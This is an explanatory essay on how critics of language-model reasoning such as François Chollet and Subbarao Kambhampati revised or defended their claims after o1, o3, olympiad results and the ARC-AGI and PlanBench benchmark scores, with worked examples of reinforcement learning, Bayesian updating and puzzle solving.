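# How critics of language-model reasoning responded to o1, o3 and olympiad results

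## What the critics claimed before September 2024

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. After ChatGPT brought LLMs to the public in late 2022, whether they can reason became one of the main disputes in artificial intelligence. Several prominent researchers argued that they cannot. In their view, the models only retrieve and recombine what people have already written, and their fluent prose hides this. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely known "reasoning model", and over the next two years o1 and its successors passed many tests that earlier models had failed. How well the critics responded depends on what each of them had claimed beforehand, and those claims differed more than the slogan "LLMs can't reason" suggests.

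### How a language model answers

Given the earlier tokens in a text, the network estimates the probability of every token that could come next, written P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and runs the network again, repeating until the answer is complete. Statisticians had long built small "n-gram" models on the same principle. Subbarao Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, described the model behind the first ChatGPT as roughly a 3,001-gram model, because it predicted each token from about the 3,000 before it.

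A single run of the network does a limited amount of work, which limits what a model can figure out before it produces the next token. Writing out intermediate steps gets around this. A school problem that the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel read out in June 2024, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, illustrates how. A class has 30 students; one-fifth are 12 years old, one-third are 13 and one-tenth are 11. How many are some other age? A model that answers at once has to do the whole calculation before its first token. If it first writes that the groups number 6, 10 and 3, for a total of 19, it only has to subtract 19 from 30 to get 11.

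This intermediate text is called the chain of thought. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) recounts that researchers had found by 2022 that a prompt as short as "Let's think step by step" could elicit it. The critics of 2023 and 2024 therefore already knew about models that wrote out their working, but they had not yet seen models heavily trained to do it well.

### What reasoning models added

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) attributes o1's improvement to that training. The method is reinforcement learning, in which a model makes attempts and training makes the behavior that earned a reward more likely. OpenAI published few details, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described its own version in January 2025, and that version is simple enough to follow step by step.

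For each question the model writes 16 complete attempts. A program then checks the final answers, by comparing them with the known result in mathematics or by running test cases on computer code. Each attempt i gets a reward rᵢ, and the training procedure compares it with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

An update to the network makes attempts with a positive A more probable and those with a negative A less probable. Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which this example leaves out.) The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right attempt gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Nobody grades the working, but if double-checking a line or abandoning a failed approach leads to more right answers, training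 reinforces the habit. The method is usually called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the fact that it needs no human feedback as an advance.

During training, DeepSeek tested its experimental model DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition for high-school students in which every answer is a number. Accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the responses grew longer. Both accuracy and length jumped when DeepSeek doubled the maximum response length late in training.

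Longer answers take more computation to produce. Researchers call this test-time compute, as distinct from the computation used in training. A developer can also use more of it by running the same question many times and choosing among the answers. OpenAI reported o1's results with both methods on the same competition. With one attempt per problem, o1 scored 74%. It scored 83% when the most common of 64 answers counted, and 93% when a learned scoring function chose among 1,000. GPT-4o, OpenAI's earlier general-purpose model, averaged 12%, so the improvement to 74% did not depend on repeated attempts.

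### Four claims in one slogan

The claim that language models cannot reason can be about behaviour, mechanism, the future or meaning. A critic can be wrong about one and right about another, so a dated example of each is useful.

The behaviour claim is that models fail at certain tasks. François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, told Patel in June 2024 that if a model is given a novel task, such as a puzzle from his ARC-AGI benchmark, "it will fail". A task is novel in this sense if its solution method is missing from the training data; new wording or numbers aren't enough. This is the easiest of the four claims to test, provided the testers can be confident that the tasks are novel, which is hard when a model has been trained on much of the internet.

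The mechanism claim is about how models reach their answers, including correct ones. Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, argued in March 2024 that LLMs perform "universal approximate retrieval", meaning that they rebuild plausible completions word by word from what they absorbed in training and do no principled reasoning. He said correct answers would not settle the question for him, because memory and pattern-finding can also produce them. His evidence was indirect. When he disguised the names of objects and actions in planning problems, which leaves the logic unchanged, GPT-4's scores collapsed. A month earlier, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) had stated a narrower thesis in *Position*, that LLMs cannot plan or check their own work "by themselves". That wording allows for a model that plans well with an external checker.

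Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said in April 2024 that on the path to human-level intelligence an LLM is "an off-ramp, a distraction, a dead end", according to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI chief* (2024). He was still calling the approach essentially a dead end in April 2026, according to Brown University (2026). LLMs could succeed at a great deal without contradicting this forecast. He also added the condition "unless you change the architecture", so any later argument will partly be over what counts as a change.

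The claim about meaning is the oldest of the four and depends least on experiments. In July 2020, the linguist Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued in *Climbing towards NLU* that a system trained only on the form of language has "a priori no way to learn meaning", which they defined as the relation between a piece of language and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. Their definition of a language model covers systems trained *only* to predict strings. DeepSeek-R1-Zero also learned from whether its answers were correct, so it does not strictly fit that definition. This leaves open whether a reward for correct sums supplies any of the missing connection to the world.

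In practice, critics mixed these claims. In the same interview, Chollet said that models merely fetch stored programs, which is a mechanism claim, and that scaling up deep learning would not lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is a claim about the future. By general intelligence he meant the ability to master any problem quickly from very little data. There is nothing wrong with holding several claims at once, but it allows a critic whose behaviour claim has failed to defend the mechanism claim as though it had been the only one. Readers can check for this by going back to the critic's earlier wording.

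### Chollet's two definitions of reasoning

Chollet was unusually careful about the word "reasoning." When Patel objected that even a school problem requires reasoning about fractions, Chollet replied that it depends on what reasoning means and gave two definitions.

Under the first definition, a solver reasons by recognising which of its stored templates fits a problem, inserting the new values and running it. The problem about the class of 30 students fits a template in which the solver turns each fraction into a number, adds the numbers and subtracts the sum from the total. Chollet was content to let people call this reasoning, so three months before o1 he already granted that language models could reason in this sense.

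Under the second definition, the solver has no stored program for the problem and has to build one on the spot from pieces of programs it does have. He called this dramatically harder. ARC-AGI puzzles are meant to require it. Each puzzle has its own rule for turning one small coloured grid into another. The solver works out the rule from a few example pairs and applies it to a new grid.

A problem can be novel without being difficult. Chollet thought a five-year-old could solve more than half of these puzzles, while a hard examination question may need only a well-rehearsed method. He illustrated the difference between novelty and difficulty with the Caesar cipher, which encodes a message by shifting every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. He said language models could handle shifts of three or five, which are common in online examples, but failed at nine. A solver that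 had the general procedure would find every shift equally easy.

Patel pressed Chollet on where the boundary lies, pointing out that people also drill algebra for years, yet nobody says that a child who can solve any algebra problem has merely memorised algebra. Chollet conceded much of this. He said that learning to add is memorising a program, and that human thought is always some mixture of memory and reasoning. The second definition is probably weakest here, because if every new program consists of old pieces, it needs a measure of how much recombination makes a program new, and Chollet gave none. Patel then suggested that the middle layers of a network might already be combining small programs into new ones. Chollet answered that this was possible, but that such a network should then be able to solve ARC puzzles, whose solutions are very short programs. By that test, failure on ARC was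 good evidence against program-building, but success would be weaker evidence for it, since Chollet also thought that training on enough similar puzzles could produce a high score from memory.

### The results the critics had to answer

Four results come up again and again in the later argument.

- 12 September 2024: o1 solved 74% of the 2024 AIME problems with one attempt at each, by OpenAI's own account.
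- 20 December 2024: a preview of o3, OpenAI's next reasoning model, scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI-1 with 6 samples per task and 87.5% with 1,024, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).
- 21 July 2025: Google DeepMind announced 35 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal score certified by the olympiad's coordinators, as Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*.
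- 3 September 2026: OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions, and 99.9% with software that preserved its hidden working between moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

### How far a result should move a belief

Probability theory has a standard answer to how much a critic should concede after a result like these. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the result if a claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false. Simon Fraser University's *Bayes' theorem* sets out the steps:

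- prior odds = P(claim) / (1 − P(claim))
- posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds
- new probability = posterior odds / (1 + posterior odds)

Suppose a critic gives a 10% probability to the claim that language models can solve novel tasks. Then a model does well on a set of new puzzles, and the critic agrees that this was five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds of 1 to 9 by five gives 5 to 9, so the critic's new probability should be 5/14, or about 36%.

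Counting cases gives the same figure. Among 1,000 claims that each have a 10% chance of being true, about 100 would be true and 900 false. If the result turns up for half of the true claims and a tenth of the false ones, it turns up 50 + 90 = 140 times. The claim is true in 50 of those 140 cases, or 36%.

A critic at 36% still thinks the claim is more likely false than true, so continued doubt after one striking result is not a sign of stubbornness. But a critic who stays at 10% needs to argue that the likelihood ratio was close to 1.

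The same result has a different likelihood ratio for each kind of claim. The table shows how a high score on new puzzles would change the probability of the opposite of each critic's claim, starting from 10% in every case. The probabilities are invented for illustration.

| Claim | Chance of the score if true | Chance if false | Likelihood ratio | 10% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models can solve novel tasks | 50% | 10% | 5 | 36% |
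| Models build new procedures | 50% | 25% | 2 | 18% |
| This method will lead to AGI | 50% | 40% | 1.25 | 12% |
| Models grasp what speakers mean | 50% | 50% | 1 | 10% |

The second ratio is lower than the first because a very large memory, combined with many attempts, might also produce the score. The third is lower still because a method can master small puzzles but fall far short of matching people at everything. ARC Prize made a similar point when it declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI, noting that its benchmark's games have a narrow scope and fixed rules, while the real world is much more open-ended. The last ratio is 1 because coloured grids have little to do with what a speaker intends, and Fuggetta calls such a ratio neutral evidence in *Hume's Likelihood Ratios*. A different test could bear on the meaning claim. Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail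 a sufficiently sensitive test, so success at a task that really required connecting words to things would count against their prediction.

Most explanations critics later gave for high scores amount to arguments about the "chance if false" column. If the puzzles had leaked into the training data, a model that could not handle novelty might still score well. If that chance rises from 10% to 40%, the ratio in the first row drops from 5 to 1.25, and the critic's estimate should rise only from 10% to 12%. Such an explanation can be checked, for instance by running the test again on problems written after the model's training ended.

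Several results together can move a belief much further than one, because their ratios multiply. Two independent results with a ratio of 5 each would take the critic from 10% to about 74%. This calculation requires the results to be independent. OpenAI announced its olympiad result two days before Google did, and Willison (2025), in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard*, noted that the two systems had the same score and had solved the same five of the six problems. If those five suited methods already common in training data, both systems would have benefited, so the second gold medal adds much less than another factor of five.

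## François Chollet's stated condition and his revisions

Chollet's record is the easiest to check of any critic's, because he had built a test of the ability he thought language models lacked and said before the results came in what would change his mind.

In June 2024 Chollet and Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier, were launching a prize of more than $1 million for solving ARC, the puzzle benchmark now called ARC-AGI-1. Patel, in *Francois Chollet*, asked him whether a score of 80% within a year would mean that language models were on track for AGI. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" that it would happen. If it did, he would want to know how, since practice on enough similar puzzles could also produce the score. He would change his mind if he saw "a critical mass of cases" in which a model adapted on the fly to a task that was truly novel relative to its training data.

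Patel asked again later in the conversation, and this time Chollet answered, "Quite possibly, yes." His condition was that nobody had trained the model on material meant to anticipate the hidden test. He did not object to some training on ARC-like puzzles, or to letting a model write and run code.

Chollet made a real commitment, but it was hard to test because he never said how many cases would make a critical mass, and outsiders can rarely check what a company trained its model on.

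### One puzzle, step by step

An ARC-AGI-1 puzzle is small enough to solve on paper. In the invented example below, which uses the same format, each digit stands for a colour and 0 is the background.

```
Example 1              Example 2              New grid
input      output      input      output      input
2 2 0 0    4 4 0 0     0 0 0 3    0 0 0 0     7 0 0 0
2 0 0 0    4 0 0 0     0 6 0 0    0 3 0 0     0 0 5 5
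0 0 0 4    0 0 0 0     0 6 6 0    0 3 3 0     0 0 5 5
0 0 0 0    0 0 0 0     0 6 0 0    0 3 0 0     0 0 0 0
```

The solver has to produce the missing output for the new grid. Several rules fit the first example. Every 2 might become a 4 and every 4 disappear, or the shape might take the higher of the two colours. The second example rules out both, because it contains no 2s or 4s and its shape changes from 6 to 3. In each example, the input contains one connected shape and one stray cell. In the output, the shape has taken the stray cell's colour and the stray cell is gone. This rule turns the new grid's square of 5s into 7s and empties the top-left corner.

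The rule is easy to apply but hard to find from two examples. Solvers need only what Chollet called core knowledge, such as objects, counting and symmetry, which he said children have by age four.

Patel objected that models received the grids as strings of digits, which people would find hard to read too. Chollet replied that the grids are small and use only ten symbols. He also pointed to an experiment in which researchers train a language model further on some ARC tasks and then test it on small variations of them. The model does fine, so it can evidently read the grids and store a solution. He concluded that models fail on ARC because the rules are unfamiliar. That is a reasonable inference, although practising a task may also teach a model to read that task's grids better than new ones.

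Chollet put average human performance at about 85%, based on a trial with workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Patel doubted that these workers were typical. The organisers nevertheless made 85% the target for a $500,000 award.

### What o3 scored and what Chollet conceded

OpenAI passed that figure six months later, with an expensive run of a preview of o3. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the contest, tested the model on two sets of puzzles at two levels of computation:

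| Puzzles | 6 samples per task | 1,024 samples per task |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-private set (100 tasks) | 75.7% | 87.5% |
| Public set (400 tasks) | 82.8% | 91.5% |

GPT-4o had scored 5% earlier in 2024, and GPT-3 had scored 0% in 2020. The semi-private results are more informative because the public puzzles had been on the code-sharing site GitHub, where developers collect training data. o3 scored only four to seven points lower on the semi-private set, so memorized answers to published puzzles cannot explain much of its score.

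Whether o3 reached Patel's 80% depends on which run counts. Other critics objected to the number of samples, their cost and OpenAI's use of 75% of the public training puzzles. Chollet mentioned all of this in ARC Prize's announcement and still denied that brute force explained the result. He called o3 "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that it could adapt to tasks it had never encountered. In June, he had said that almost exactly this ability would change his mind.

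Chollet still thought that progress needed new ideas, arguing that training a bigger GPT-4 on more data would not have produced o3's scores. He also did not think o3 was AGI. It failed about 9% of the public puzzles even with 1,024 samples, and people found those puzzles straightforward.

Chollet attributed o3's results to search. He supposed that the model explores many chains of thought instead of fetching one stored program. Each chain describes in words a possible way to solve the task, and another model judges which ones look promising. When one approach fails, the system backtracks and tries another. In his account, the final chain of thought is a new program, assembled from pieces the model already had.

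OpenAI had not published how o3 worked, and Chollet admitted that he was speculating about the details. The announcement's claim that o3 "proves that architecture is everything" is therefore much too strong. The scores showed that something OpenAI had added after GPT-4o made a very large difference, but not whether it was a new architecture, a search procedure or a new way of training a fairly ordinary language model. DeepSeek's work, published a month later, makes the training explanation plausible.

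Chollet also named two differences between o3 and the system he had hoped for. First, o3's programs were written in words rather than code, so a computer could not run them and compare their output with the examples. Another model had to judge them, and its judgement might fail on unfamiliar problems. Second, he thought that o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled. DeepSeek-R1-Zero soon showed that a reasoning model could be trained without these, because it learned from answers that a program could check.

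### How far this was a reversal

Before o3 existed, Chollet told Patel in an interview that learning during the test was "really missing" from most language models, whose parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) stayed fixed while they answered. One of the best ARC results at the time came from Jack Cole, whose language model had only 240 million parameters and scored 35%. Cole had trained it on millions of generated puzzles. For each test puzzle, he then trained a version of the model a little further on that puzzle before it answered. Chollet said that without this last step the score would be 1 or 2%.

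He also described the kind of system he expected to succeed, one that would search through possible programs, with one neural network suggesting where to look next and another judging partial attempts. His December account of o3 closely matches this description, so he could praise o3 without abandoning his theory. The theory had always allowed for a system that adapts during the test to do well, and the result supports it on that point.

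Chollet was wrong about how hard it would be to add deliberate reasoning to large language models. Patel told him in an interview that optimistic researchers expected to do this within a couple of years, by using reinforcement learning to encourage reasoning that ends in correct answers. Chollet replied that scaling up a model's memory was the easy part and this was "the very hard and unobvious part." Knoop expected ARC to take years. OpenAI released o1 three months after the interview and described a similar method. DeepSeek later published essentially the method Patel had described.

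His use of the term "LLM" also shifted. In June he said that LLMs could not build new programs for new tasks. In December he wrote that o3 had fixed a fundamental limitation of "the LLM paradigm", which suggests that he saw o3 as partly outside that paradigm. His June claim was too broad if a language model with extra reinforcement learning is still a language model. If it isn't, the claim still holds but covers far less than it seemed to at the time, because Patel had asked him about exactly this kind of addition. The first reading seems fairer to the interview.

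His concession also deserves some caution, because ARC-AGI-1 was easier to solve without on-the-fly adaptation than its design intended. Chollet had told Patel that some of its tasks were redundant or resembled material online. ARC Prize noted in December that crude enumeration of possible programs had been able to reach up to 50% years earlier. By then, a large ensemble of low-compute entries from the public contest could score 81% on the private puzzles. o3's score of 75.7% is therefore weaker evidence of adaptation than it would be on a test that only an adaptive solver could pass. The jump from GPT-4o to o3 is more persuasive, because neither system had an enumeration program written for ARC.

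### ARC-AGI-2 and a forecast that came true

In the same announcement, Chollet predicted that the next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-2, would still be hard for o3. Early data suggested that o3 would score under 30% even with a lot of computation, while a smart person could score over 95% without training. ARC-AGI-2 keeps the format of coloured grids and examples, but its puzzles are harder for AI.

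The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at the medium setting. This was consistent with Chollet's forecast but did not test it cleanly, because the forecast concerned high computation and OpenAI confirmed that the released model differed from the preview. Even so, the score is so low that the ability Chollet had praised in December must have been narrower than "adapting to tasks it has never encountered" suggests.

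The forecast soon stopped being a guide to newer models. By spring 2026, the blogger ddxgz was calling ARC-AGI-2 almost saturated in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, meaning that the best scores were close to the maximum. By the middle of the year, the best scores were above 90%.

Part of the rise may have come from training aimed at the benchmark. In a Hacker News discussion involving the user intenex, another commenter quoted a February 2026 post in which Chollet said that big laboratories had directly targeted "ARC-2", and that scores on its successor would rise fast if they did the same again. By his standard of June 2024, points gained this way should count for less. But the quoted post does not give the number of those points, so it is hard to know how much to discount the rise.

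ARC-AGI-2 also tested Chollet's preference for program search. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a program with no neural network that looks for short rules to explain each puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using about 30 seconds of CPU time on each. Combined with the previous year's winning neural entry, it scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, more than either scored alone. Chollet had argued for such a combination in 2024. The idea holds up well within the contest's tight hardware limits, but the large reasoning models scored much higher with far more computation.

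### ARC-AGI-3 and the two harnesses

For the third version, in March 2026, ARC Prize replaced the worked examples with turn-based games. The player receives no instructions and has to try actions to learn what they do, work out the rules and what counts as winning, and then plan how to reach the goal. ARC Prize reports that people can solve all of the games.

Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* reported that the best language models scored below 1% in April. Newer models did no better that spring, when ddxgz recorded 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In July, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%. GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores at the start of September.

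The difference came from the harness, which is the software around a model during a test. In the Standard harness a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's own developer designed. For Astra, it preserved the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long histories so that they still fitted. ARC Prize ran Astra in both, at six levels of reasoning effort:

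| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Being able to keep its earlier reasoning mattered more to Astra than how hard it reasoned at each move. With effort set to none, it did 34 points better in the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* drew attention to this gap and to a common error in the news coverage, including its own. Reporters had set Astra's 99.9% against the 7.8% of OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol had used the Standard harness. The like-for-like comparison is 62.7% against 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement. (Chollet gave the Standard figure as 66% in a post,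 but ARC Prize's published table has 62.7%.)

Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* described the adapter as proprietary and closed to rival developers, but TNW noted that it uses documented features available to any developer using OpenAI's models. A better harness can also help other companies' models. TNW reported that one built by Nvidia took Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level.

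The Standard harness score is better for comparing one company's model with another's, because all of them work under the same restrictions. The Provider Adapter score seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players can remember their private thoughts from one move to the next. ARC Prize expects a future AGI to solve the games in the Standard harness as well. In 2024, Chollet asked whether a model could adapt to something new, and even a score of 62.7% suggests that Astra often did.

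### A mistaken prediction about efficiency

Chollet sees intelligence as learning quickly from little experience, so completing a game would not have been enough to satisfy him. A system might do that by trying thousands of moves until something worked. ARC Prize therefore counted actions. It tested about 500 members of the public, without selecting them for skill at puzzles, and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions among the players who completed it.

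Before the launch, ARC Prize had expected this number to keep separating people from machines. It thought a model might solve a game but would probably need much more exploration than a person. After testing Astra, ARC Prize acknowledged that this had not happened. In the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer per level. The expectation still holds for brute-force methods, but once leading models have worked out how a game functions, they generally play it about as efficiently as people do.

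This result is stronger evidence against Chollet's old position than the headline score, because action efficiency is close to what he meant by intelligence and the organisation he co-founded had said in advance which way it expected the result to go. But it comes from the more generous harness and concerns games whose rules never change. The test also doesn't count the reasoning a model does between moves, so a model can be efficient with actions without being efficient with computation.

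Astra's notes give some idea of how it managed this. In one game, it recorded the level, the rotation of a hub and the lengths of several mechanisms in a compressed notation it had made up. It then wrote plans as ordered changes to those lengths. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Gary Marcus, another long-standing critic, took this as vindication of his case for symbolic models.

The notes also bear on Chollet's 2024 complaint that o3's programs were only descriptions in words. ARC Prize tried Astra in a third harness, PRO-LONG, which let it write and run code. In an unfamiliar maze game with guards, Astra first wrote a program to find routes, later added programs for combat and moving patrols, and used another to check its predictions against what happened on screen. ARC Prize cautions that PRO-LONG measures the model and its tools together, and that the human testers had no such tools.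 But Chollet had told Patel that giving a model a code interpreter was legitimate, so by his own rules this behaviour should count.

It remains unclear whether Astra met the other half of Chollet's 2024 condition. The hidden games were new to Astra, but ARC Prize does not say in its account whether OpenAI had trained it on many games designed to resemble them.

### What Chollet predicted, and when

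Chollet has been more willing to say what would count as progress towards AGI than to predict the year it will arrive. His most precise forecast in the June 2024 interview with Patel was that there would be more software engineers in five years, which can't be checked until 2029.

In his February 2026 post, as quoted in the Hacker News discussion, Chollet expected models to saturate ARC-AGI-3 in "about one year" and warned about laboratories targeting it. In April, according to Semafor, he told *Fast Company* that any rapid improvement on the test would represent real progress towards AGI. The two statements are in some tension, because if targeting alone could raise scores quickly, a rapid rise is weaker evidence of real progress than the April statement implies.

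Chollet seems to have accepted the rise as real when it came. Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026), a Portuguese report based on an article in The Decoder, says that he said progress was twice as fast as he had expected and moved his AGI forecast earlier. The report doesn't give the old or new forecast date.

The phrase "twice as fast" probably refers to the lifetime of the benchmark rather than the speed of AI research in general. Chollet had allowed about a year for ARC-AGI-3, and Astra's result in the Provider Adapter came a little over five months after the launch. One participant in the intenex discussion objected to treating a casual remark about a benchmark as a precise gauge of acceleration, and that seems right. The direction of the change still matters, because an early critic of language models now expects AGI sooner as a result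 of what one of them did.

A month later, on 3 October 2026, TechRadar published *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026), which reprinted his remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. The remark seemed to suggest the opposite, but it comes from the June 2024 interview, before o1, and is not his response to Astra.

In the interview he gave two reasons for the remark. OpenAI had led other companies to stop publishing their most advanced research, and the excitement over language models had drawn people and money away from other ideas. He called language models "more of an off-ramp" on the way to AGI. Later results do not affect the complaint about secrecy, and there is no way to test whether a more varied field would have moved faster. But the off-ramp claim has come to look less plausible, because the systems he has since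 praised for adapting to novelty were built on language models by OpenAI, the company he accused of delaying progress.

### Did each new version move the goalposts?

A sceptic could say that Chollet has repeatedly moved the goalposts. On this view, he creates a test that language models fail, and when a model passes it, he says that the model is not AGI and that a harder test is coming.

The dates do not support the simplest form of this accusation. Chollet told Patel in June 2024, when language models were still doing badly on ARC, that he wanted to release a second version. He also said that solving the first would probably not be AGI in itself, only a huge milestone. According to ARC Prize, ARC-AGI-2 had been in preparation since 2022, and work on a third version had begun by December. The organisers had also announced before o3 that they would keep the grand prize open until someone published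 a reproducible solution, so withholding it from OpenAI's closed model did not change the rules.

ARC's stated purpose has been fairly steady. In 2024 Chollet described it as a measure of how close AI was to AGI and as a source of ideas for researchers. In September 2026 ARC Prize said that the series measures the "residual gap" between current AI and AGI. The series needs new versions because a test that every leading model passes can no longer show where the gap is.

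The publicity around the tests was often less careful. In the 2024 interview, Knoop called ARC a uniquely important AGI evaluation. Semafor reported that, according to the foundation, ARC-AGI-3 would provide a warning when true AGI arrived. Less than six months later, OpenAI announced that Astra "saturates" the test, while Knoop wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", as TNW reported. ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that saturating the benchmark would not prove AGI. Readers who had seen only the claim about a warning could reasonably feel that somebody had changed the terms.

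A more serious problem is how people interpret the low scores. The designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for current models, so models will almost inevitably score poorly on a new version at first, however close they are to AGI. The results below 1% in the spring of 2026 showed that a gap existed but gave very little indication of how long it would last. Commentators who took them as a sign that language models were far from adapting to novelty had to revise that view within months.

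How long each version lasted is more informative. ARC-AGI-1, released in 2019, lasted about five years. ARC-AGI-2 lasted a little over one year, and ARC-AGI-3 lasted less than six months in the more generous harness. Some of this acceleration must come from increased attention, since few laboratories cared about ARC before 2024 and several have worked on it since. But attention can hardly explain all of it, because the games are hidden and the model also plays them with fewer actions than most people.

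In December 2024, Chollet set an end point for the ARC-AGI series. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. This criterion can show him to be wrong, though slowly, because it depends on how ingenious the task writers are. ARC-AGI-3 still met it, since ordinary people could play the games.

The next version of the benchmark, ARC-AGI-4, may not be easy for ordinary people. ARC Prize says it is exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Case and Danger already describe ARC-AGI-4 as a test of open-ended innovation, which most people do not find easy. Unless the designers find a form of it that untrained volunteers can manage, the benchmark will compare AI systems with unusually creative people instead of ordinary ones, and the charge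 of moving the goalposts will be much harder to answer.

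## Critics who re-ran their own tests on o1

Other critics besides Chollet had their own tests. Subbarao Kambhampati's group had a planning benchmark, and the linguist R. Thomas McCoy and his colleagues had a collection of ciphers and word puzzles on which earlier models made telling mistakes. Both groups ran their tests on o1 within weeks of its release and published the scores. This is a good way for critics to respond because the questions predate the model and earlier scores are available for comparison. It doesn't prevent critics from adding harder questions afterwards, as both groups did.

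### Blocksworld and its disguise

Kambhampati's group created PlanBench, a set of planning problems, in 2022 and kept testing new models on 600 of them. A plan here is a sequence of actions that leads from a given starting state to a goal. The 600 problems come from Blocksworld, in which a hand rearranges blocks on a table. The hand holds one block at a time and can lift a block only if nothing is on top of it. Each problem has three to five blocks and takes 2 to 16 steps.

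In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) used four blocks in one of the problems they gave o1. The blue block starts on the orange one, and the red and yellow blocks each sit alone on the table. The goal is to have the orange block on the blue one.

Mystery Blocksworld contains the same problem in other words. An empty hand becomes "harmony", a block on the table has "planet", a block with nothing on it has "province", and a block on top of another "craves" it. At the start, object b craves object c, and the goal is that c craves b. In a third version, random strings replace all the names. The correct plan has the same four steps each time:

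| Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Unstack blue from orange | Feast b from c | wio5amhq7814n006 object_1 object_2 |
| Put down blue | Succumb b | kip9uw781pv62umn object_1 |
| Pick up orange | Attack c | u64y1a9apusmslxb object_2 |
| Stack orange on blue | Overcome c from b | j4gv801gnu2it0yj object_2 object_1 |

The disguised problem gives every rule the solver needs without mentioning blocks. Attack c, for instance, requires province c, planet c and harmony. Province c is missing at the start because b craves c. Feast b from c supplies province c but ends harmony, so the next step must restore harmony, and Succumb b does. Attack c is then possible, and Overcome c from b reaches the goal.

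A conventional planning program treats names as arbitrary labels, so it does equally well on every version. A system that relies on remembering the many texts about stacking blocks on the internet, however, lacks the words that prompt its recall when the problems no longer mention blocks. If a model does well on the plain problems and scores almost zero on the disguised ones, recall is the most likely explanation for its score on the plain ones.

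A smaller drop in score is harder to interpret, because the disguise also makes the problems more laborious to solve. People would probably make more mistakes too if they had to remember that "succumb" means putting something down. The group tried to rule out this explanation for GPT-4 by giving it a complete dictionary for translating the disguised problems back into blocks, but it still solved only 10%.

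### What o1 scored on PlanBench

The group tested o1-preview, the early version that OpenAI released in September 2024:

| Problems | Best earlier model | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 62.6% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 97.8% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4.3% (GPT-4) | 52.8% |
| Random names | 0% | 37.3% |

The group used random names because the Mystery vocabulary had been public for some time and OpenAI might have trained o1 on it. The share of problems solved fell from 52.8% to 37.3%, but the group also changed the prompt format, so leaked vocabulary may explain only part of the fall, or none of it. Even the lower figure is hard to reconcile with the idea that o1 only retrieves, because o1-preview solved 224 of the 600 problems using action names, such as wio5amhq7814n006, that nobody had written about before.

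Valmeekam and colleagues called o1's result a "quantum improvement" and wrote that o1 seemed to be an approximate reasoner, whereas its predecessors were approximate retrievers. They then looked for limits to the improvement and quickly found some.

o1-preview did worse on longer problems. It solved 23.6% of 110 undisguised problems with 6 to 20 blocks, whose shortest solutions take 20 to 40 steps, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28 steps. A solver that had fully mastered the procedure for stacking blocks should not do so much worse as problems get longer. But the group also noticed that o1-preview's use of hidden reasoning tokens levelled off on harder problems, and suspected that OpenAI had capped the number of tokens, which would have lowered the score.

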